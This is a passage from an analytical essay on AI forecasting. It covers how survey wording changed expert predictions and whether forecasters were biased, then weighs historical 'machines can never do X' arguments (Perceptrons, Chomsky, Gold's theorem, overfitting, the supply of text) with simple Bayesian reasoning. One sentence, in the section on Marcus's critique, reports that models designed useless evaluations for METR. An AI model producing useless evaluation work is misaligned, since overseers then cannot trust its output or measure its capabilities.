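The Top 40 song is one of the larger discrepancies. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median answer from researchers asked for a number of years was exactly ten. The median probability the other group gave for these tasks was below 50 per cent for seven, exactly 50 for five and above 50 for three, and these medians averaged 42 per cent. Asking for a probability therefore made researchers sound more pessimistic, but usually by less than the song suggests. The history essay is a more serious inconsistency, because a median of seven years implies a chance of more than 50 per cent within ten.

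Asking about jobs instead of tasks made a much larger difference. When AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer for a 50 per cent chance was 40 years. When it asked first about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then about all occupations, the median was 90 years. Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every job no later than they can do every task. For a period of 20 years, the median probability was 10 per cent for all tasks and 0.01 per cent for all jobs.

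Wording can therefore determine whether a group of experts sounds bold or cautious, particularly about distant events, but it cannot explain the misses on mathematics. Researchers who gave dates put the Putnam 35 years away, and those who estimated probabilities gave it a 50 per cent chance only at 50 years. These forecasts were 26 and 41 years too late. Both groups also put laundry before the Putnam, so wording cannot explain that ordering either.

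### Whether there was a general bias

Even if much of this is true, forecasters may not have been too pessimistic about AI overall, and Prieto's analysis is the best evidence that they weren't. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear answers, and the forecasts on those questions showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing and in the number of research papers.

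When the tournament forecasts were too high, they were often much too high. If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, one in five of the results below the median forecast should fall below the 10th percentile. In the tournament, more than half did. Metaculus forecasters did only slightly better than someone who spread the probability evenly over the allowed range. These errors look more like a lack of knowledge than a settled belief that AI would disappoint.

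Prieto warned that some of the questions had little to do with AI progress, such as the number of papers posted over six months, which may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The finding of no overall bias is therefore weak evidence about forecasts for the years in which AI surprised people most.

Hindsight and selective repetition also make past forecasts look worse than they were. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the usual response to GPT-3 in May 2020 was disappointment, but within half a year researchers were explaining how they had predicted its success all along. Once a result seems obvious, people who failed to predict it look foolish, even if their doubts were reasonable on the evidence they had. Readers also repeat a confident "never" far more often than a forecast that turned out about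 right, such as the 2016 researchers' total of nine tasks.

The sceptic's strongest point is that capable robots have come late. Forecasters expected machines to master physical work before difficult mathematics, but the reverse happened. If household robots had arrived in 2022 and Olympiad gold were still decades away, people would now be asking why the experts had been so wrong about robots. Much of the 2016 error was therefore about which skills machines would master first. That is a weaker excuse for forecasts made after 2021. By then language and mathematics were clearly moving faster than expected, yet forecasts for both still came in low.

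### A change of mind in November 2026

Some forecasters may now be overcorrecting. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. He thought it would then equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

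Progress in mathematics was a major reason the forecasts came in low. Patel recalled that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord had written that AI could prove theorems but showed very little sign of asking profound new questions. Patel accepted this objection but replied that it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, he argued, whereas AI companies mainly want a change that measurably improves a model, and finding one is closer to solving a well-defined problem.

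He also cited evidence from inside the companies. METR had spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

Patel stood by his old complaint. Eleven days later he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium problems but still could not be his video editor. However, he now expected such weaknesses to disappear sooner, because he thought AI would do much of the research needed to remove them. This forecast avoids the mistake of assuming that methods will stay the same, but it relies heavily on AI research being like mathematics, the field where progress has been fastest.

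In the debate that Patel hosted two weeks after the essay, Erdil was not convinced. He put the chance that AI would greatly speed up its own development over the next three years, using a roughly fixed supply of chips and data, at 10 to 20 per cent. His median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, put the chance of such an acceleration above 50 per cent. Both accepted that AI had become very good at mathematics. They disagreed about whether better AI researchers could keep finding large improvements without many more chips to test them on, and no theorem about language models or record of past forecasts resolves this question.

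Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of these revisions but thought many came months late, from people "fixing their failure to update previously". He also worried that some were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He put the chance that an AI able to take over AI research would arrive that year at somewhat below 50 per cent.

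## How much to trust an argument that scaling cannot do something

Long before language models existed, people argued that certain machines could never do certain things, and several of those arguments are old enough to judge. The famous ones usually contained something true, but people went wrong when they applied a result about one kind of system, or one standard of success, much more broadly.

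### One layer of weights

*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) studied a simple neural network that decides whether a picture has some property. Each unit takes part of the picture as input and outputs 1 or 0. The network multiplies each output by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold.

Minsky and Papert proved that if each unit sees only a small region, no choice of weights lets a perceptron detect whether a figure is connected. Three long parallel lines are enough to show why. At the left end, a short bar joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom line, and a second bar does the same at the right end. If both bars go to the top, the bottom line is disconnected. Moving either bar down connects all three lines, but moving both leaves the top line disconnected.

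Suppose the network's total is 1 below the threshold when both bars are at the top. Moving either bar down alone must raise the total by more than 1. No unit takes input from both ends, so moving both bars down must raise the total by more than 2. The network then wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

The theorem is correct, and no training method can overcome it. Minsky later pointed out that backpropagation, the standard way to train multilayer networks, does not refute anything in the book, because the theorems are about whether suitable weights exist.

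Many readers concluded that neural networks were a dead end. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, replied that the book had shown "something much less", namely serious limits on networks with one layer of weights. He admitted that the book had misleadingly suggested that such networks were the heart of the field. The problem in the three lines is to tell whether two inputs differ, and by the 1980s a network with an extra layer had learned to solve it after 2,232 rounds of training.

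Minsky and Papert's argument failed where they extended it from one layer to many without proof. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", which O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology.

A network needs far fewer layers to recognise connected figures than Minsky went on to claim. He estimated, while conceding that he had no decent proof, that it would need about as many layers as the picture has points. One layer can mark which neighbouring black points touch. Two more can find every pair of points joined by a path of up to two steps, by checking whether some third point touches both. Each further pair of layers doubles the path length. In a picture of 20 by 20 points, no path needs more than 399 steps, so nine doublings and about 20 layers are enough, compared with about 400 on Minsky's estimate. Each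 doubling takes about 64 million units, one for every combination of three points, which is a lot of computation but far less than the exponential amount he expected.

The same doubling weakens a limit on transformers. If standard conjectures hold, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't tell in one forward pass whether arbitrarily large networks are connected. But *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) describes a transformer that can handle networks with twice as many points for every two layers added. With 32 layers it can handle on the order of a hundred points, and with 80 more than a billion, far more than fit in any prompt. This construction shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports that simplified transformers with L layers can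 learn the task for paths of up to 3ᴸ steps, but only from the right data.

### Colorless green ideas

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Probably neither string had ever occurred in English, so he concluded that any statistical model would reject both for the same reason. Yet English speakers recognise that only the first is grammatical. Many linguists took this to mean that statistics could not explain grammar.

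Pereira's *Formal grammar and information theory* (2000) identified the argument's hidden assumption that a statistical model must give zero probability to anything absent from its data. That is true of a model that only counts past occurrences. But statisticians already had ways to reserve some probability for unseen events, including the Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, four years before the argument appeared.

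Pereira also tested Chomsky's example on a very simple model. It predicts each word from the previous one by way of 16 hidden classes, which it learns from text:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c=1}^{16}p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid c)$$

Here x is the previous word, y is the next word and c is a class. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table of all word pairs would have 100 million entries, while this model has about 320,000. Words that are used in similar ways share classes, so the model can give "green ideas" a reasonable probability even if the phrase never appeared in its training text. After training on newspaper text, it assigned Chomsky's sentence a probability about 200,000 times that of the reversed version.

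Sprouse and colleagues (2018) do not think a theory of grammar can be based on the probabilities of word strings, but they accept that Chomsky's argument fails for these two strings. Using the frequencies of three-word sequences, they found the grammatical sentence about 38 times as probable as the other string. The ratio depends on the model, but both results favour the grammatical sentence. Chomsky wrongly treated a weakness of the crudest statistical model as a weakness of all statistical models. He was still right that probable and grammatical are different things, since a common mistake can be more probable than a correct but bizarre sentence.

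### Gold's theorem

Ten years later, E. Mark Gold proved a theorem about learning a language from examples. The learner receives sentences from an unknown language and guesses the language after each one. It is never told which strings are not sentences. It succeeds if it eventually settles permanently on the right language, whatever order the sentences come in. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains why, for certain collections of languages, no learner can succeed on every language in the collection.

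The idea also works with numbers. Suppose the unknown set is either every whole number, including the negatives, or only the whole numbers from some negative number up, such as −3. A learner that settles on "every whole number" after a finite list of examples may be wrong, because one of the smaller sets also fits, but it will fail if that is the answer and it never settles on it.

Some cognitive scientists concluded from Gold's theorem that children must be born with knowledge that narrows the possibilities, since they learn to speak even though they rarely hear which sentences are wrong. Johnson points out that this argument relies on a definition of learning that doesn't fit children. Gold required the learner to identify the language exactly from every possible sequence of examples, however unhelpful, but set no time limit. A child only has to acquire something close enough to the language,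 from normal conversation, within a few years. Johnson compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic but doesn't cause problems for people who use calculators.

The mismatch is even greater for a language model, because it has to write sentences rather than identify their language. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves that a program can eventually produce only valid new examples for any list of candidate languages, even an infinite one. In the number puzzle, the program can always be right by answering with a positive number larger than any it has seen, even though it never learns where the set begins.

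It also never produces −2, even when −2 belongs to the set. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) describes a later proof that generating a language in its full breadth is as hard as Gold's original task. Requiring a model to cover everything a language allows therefore brings back Gold's difficulty, but people don't cover everything a language allows either.

Others questioned whether Gold had found the right obstacle. Chater and Vitányi's *'Ideal learning' of natural language* reports positive results about learning from correct examples alone. Clark and Lappin (2013) argue that the real difficulty is how much computation learning takes, not how much information the examples contain.

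### Networks too large for their data

A curve with enough adjustable numbers can overfit, meaning that it passes through every point in a set of measurements but predicts the next one badly. Pereira's article states the usual expectation that, for a fixed amount of data, the gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones grows with the model's complexity. Many researchers inferred that a network with more parameters than examples would memorise the examples and learn little else.

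The theory behind this expectation consists mostly of upper bounds. They guarantee that a simple enough model will not do much worse on new data than on its training data, but they do not prove that a complex model will. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of complexity, and Pereira warned that it could mislead even for simple curves. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks could memorise pictures with random labels. When trained on the correct labels, the same networks classified new pictures well, so their ability to memorise did not stop them from generalising.

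Large language models mostly avoided the problem in a simpler way, by reading most of their text only once. The largest Llama 3 model had about 37 training tokens for every parameter. Overfitting returns when a model reads the same text many times. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, describe an earlier scaling law that adds a penalty to the loss:

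$$P\,(R-1)^{\delta}\left(\frac{N}{U^{\gamma}}\right)^{\kappa}$$

N is the number of parameters, U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes through them. The other letters are fitted constants. The penalty is zero for a single pass.

On a dataset of 100 million tokens, the earlier training recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and more computation then made it worse. Someone who saw only that curve could have concluded that the dataset allowed no lower loss. Baron and colleagues adjusted the training settings as the models and the number of passes over the data grew, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. The loss fell to 3.27 with the same computation and below 3.20 with ten times as much, so the earlier limit was due at least partly to the recipe. The dataset was about one 150,000th the size of Llama 3's, so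 the exact gains may not carry over to large models.

### The supply of text

Another kind of argument accepts that scaling works but predicts that developers will run out of something they need. The best-known version predicts a shortage of human-written text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the usable public stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80 per cent chance that developers would be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

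A 2022 paper predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Two discoveries moved that date to 2028. Carefully filtered web pages proved better for training than curated collections of books and papers, which made the estimated stock five times larger. Models could also be trained on the same text more than once without much harm, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. According to *q0* (2026), earlier research found repeated text nearly as valuable as fresh text for up to about four passes.

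Elon Musk declared the supply exhausted much sooner, saying that AI training had used up the sum of human knowledge "basically last year" (Fortune, 2025). But Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) describes a strong reasoning model whose developers first trained it on 30 trillion tokens of human-written material and avoided text from other models. The two versions of DeepSeek V4 were trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder. Each of these datasets is about a tenth of the estimated stock.

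Llama 3 had been trained on 15 trillion tokens two years earlier. If datasets keep doubling every two years, they will reach 300 trillion tokens around the start of 2033. This estimate is rough, because the leading American companies may use more text than they disclose, and much of the unused text may be of poor quality. Shortages can also come earlier in some languages. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content.

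The stock of text is finite, so the premise is sound, but whether it implies a ceiling depends on what developers do when text becomes scarce. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that training larger models on the same text could still bring gains equivalent to a hundredfold increase in computation before progress levelled off. They expected developers to avoid this plateau by using artificial text, other kinds of data and more efficient training. Reinforcement learning already supplies new training text in mathematics and programming, where a verifier can pick out the correct answers.

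### Five questions for an argument

These cases suggest five questions about a new argument. The first, from the perceptron case, is which system the argument covers. The second, from the doubling trick, is whether the conclusion holds at sizes that anyone will build or use. The third is whether the argument would also imply that people can't do the task, since Gold's theorem applies to every learner, including children. The fourth, from Chomsky's example, is what the easiest way around the argument would be, which may already exist. The fifth is whether the argument makes a dated prediction that can be checked against events, as the forecasts about text did. The table applies these questions to the four main arguments about language models.

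| Question | Text lacks physical knowledge | Errors compound | Theorems about generation | Failures of next-token training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which system does it cover? | One that learns only from text | One that cannot repair mistakes | One that writes in a fixed order with little private memory, or answers in one pass | One that learns only from finished answers that hide the working |
| Does it hold at achievable sizes? | Unproved, and its best-known example failed | Only if uncaught errors stay common | Probably for factoring large numbers; often not for one-pass limits | Yes in small models on special puzzles; little effect on ordinary text |
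| Would it rule out people? | Partly, since blind children learn basic physics without sight | Yes, if people could not correct themselves | Yes for solving hard problems; no for limits on memory, since people can keep notes | No, since people do not learn only this way |
| What is the cheapest escape? | Add images and actions | Check the work and correct it | Write hidden notes first | Show the working, or reward correct answers |
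| Did it give a dated prediction? | No | No | No | No |

An argument that a model cannot do something can be correct even if it would also apply to people. A model that cannot factor a 600-digit number has a real limit, but people can't do it either, so the limit is no reason to expect the model to fall short of human ability.

All four escapes let the model keep writing one token at a time. Three need no new kind of network, and the fourth needs only a way to turn images and movements into sequences. The arguments can still be useful, and the more exactly an argument describes the system it covers, the easier it is to see what to change. For example, the research on training failures identified a specific weakness and pointed towards remedies, which is more useful than a broad claim that language models can't plan.

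### How far to change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that some limit is real. If it is real, someone will very probably offer a persuasive argument for it, say 90 per cent of the time. If it is not, someone may offer one anyway, say 60 per cent of the time. After hearing the argument, the forecaster should put the probability of a real limit at

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.6}=0.6$$

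The change is small because persuasive arguments are common in both cases. A second, independent argument of the same strength would raise the probability to 69 per cent. If two critics rely on the same intuition, however, the second adds little evidence.

A theorem about the exact system and size in question deserves far more weight. If such a proof would appear 90 per cent of the time when the limit is real, and 1 per cent of the time when it is not, because of an undetected error, then finding one raises the probability that the limit is real from 50 to 99 per cent. Most theorem-based arguments about language models lose this advantage when someone applies them to a system with private notes or tools.

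Even a real limit may not stop AI from doing the task, because developers can change the method. Suppose they have a 40 per cent chance of getting a system to do it within ten years if the limit is real, and a 70 per cent chance if it is not. Before the argument, the forecast for success is 55 per cent. Afterwards it is

$$0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.7=0.52$$

or 52 per cent. A forecaster who treats the argument as a veto and says 2 per cent has gone far beyond the evidence.

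A dated prediction can change the estimate more. Suppose the critic also predicts that no system of this kind will do the task within two years. Suppose too that the chance of success in that time is 50 per cent if there is no limit. If two years pass without success, the probability of a real limit rises from 60 to 75 per cent. If a system succeeds, that probability drops to zero.

All these inputs are illustrative, and the 60 per cent is the hardest to estimate. A list of famous mistakes would make it look too high, because people remember the arguments that failed. Others have held up very well. Nobody has built a perpetual motion machine, and Alan Turing's 1936 proof still rules out a program that can tell whether any given program will ever stop.

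### Whether progress vindicates the critics

Critics can reply that AI improved because developers took the limits seriously. Marcus argued in May 2026 that much of the recent progress probably came from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters, verifiers and the software that manages a model's work, rather than from larger models. He has long recommended combining neural networks with explicit rules, an approach called neurosymbolic AI, and he thinks this progress vindicates it.

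This is the strongest defence of the critics, and part of it is right. Next-token training on text did not produce the systems of 2026 by itself, so anyone who predicted only that it would not be enough was arguably right. A proof checker such as Lean is also the kind of symbolic program Marcus wanted.

The rival reading is that the network solves most of the problem itself and uses tools much as people do. Lean was more than ten years old when Claude used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Lean can check a proof, but a person or another system has to come up with it.

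A fair test would run an old model and a new one, each with and without the same tools. If the strong form of Marcus's explanation is right, the new model should do hardly better than the old one without tools, and the old model should improve greatly with them. If the rival explanation is right, most of the new model's advantage should remain without tools.

The answer could also be a mixture. Suppose the old model scores 10 per cent without tools and 20 per cent with them, while the new one scores 40 and 80. Tools add 10 points to the old model's score and 40 to the new one's, because better models make better use of them. How much of the total rise of 70 points, from 10 to 80 per cent, came from tools therefore depends on which model is used to measure their effect.

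Verifiers in training complicate the comparison further. A program checked DeepSeek-R1's answers during training, so critics can say that next-token prediction was not enough. But the model had no checker, calculator or program interpreter during the test, when it reached its near-perfect score on MATH. The network itself had acquired the ability, which counts against anyone who said that such a network could not.

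Marcus expects these techniques to work best in areas such as coding and mathematics, where formal checks apply, so another test is how far the gains spread. Models designed useless evaluations for METR, which fits his view, but reasoning models have spread to many other fields, which counts against it. Steady progress on work that no program can check would be strong evidence against his view, and a long stall would support it.

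Marcus's prediction about Claude Mythos can help settle this. He expected it to complete less than 20 per cent, and perhaps less than 10 per cent, of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid online work. Without such predictions, critics could claim vindication whatever happened, by treating failures as evidence that a limit is real and successes as evidence that someone found a way around it.

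The credit critics of scaling get should also depend on what they said beforehand. In 2019, Marcus and Davis asked for hybrid systems, but they also asked for hand-built common sense, which developers largely did without.

### Trend lines without a mechanism

Someone who has learned to distrust claims of impossibility may make the opposite mistake and extrapolate a trend without asking what drives it. Marcus calls this the trillion-pound baby fallacy. An eight-pound baby that kept doubling its weight every four months would pass a trillion pounds soon after its twelfth birthday.

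People know that a baby's growth will slow because they have seen adults. No one has seen where AI progress levels off, so the comparison is a good reason to expect an eventual slowdown but can't be used to predict when it will come. Extending a measured trend has been one of the better ways to forecast AI over a year or two, but over ten years the result depends much more on whether the causes of the trend can continue.

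Dividing a trend into its causes helps because some causes have limits that are easier to see. Epoch AI found that the time companies spend training their leading models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that training runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense, and expects companies to reach that length around 2027. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018.

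Even a limit that is real, close and easy to explain may only slow progress down. If training computation has been growing fourfold a year, and longer training runs account for a factor of 1.4, it would still grow about 2.9-fold a year once runs stopped getting longer. Over five years, computation would increase about 190 times instead of about 1,000. Under the formula from the GPT-3 paper, the loss would then fall by roughly 22 per cent instead of 28. Companies could make up some of the difference by training on more chips at once.
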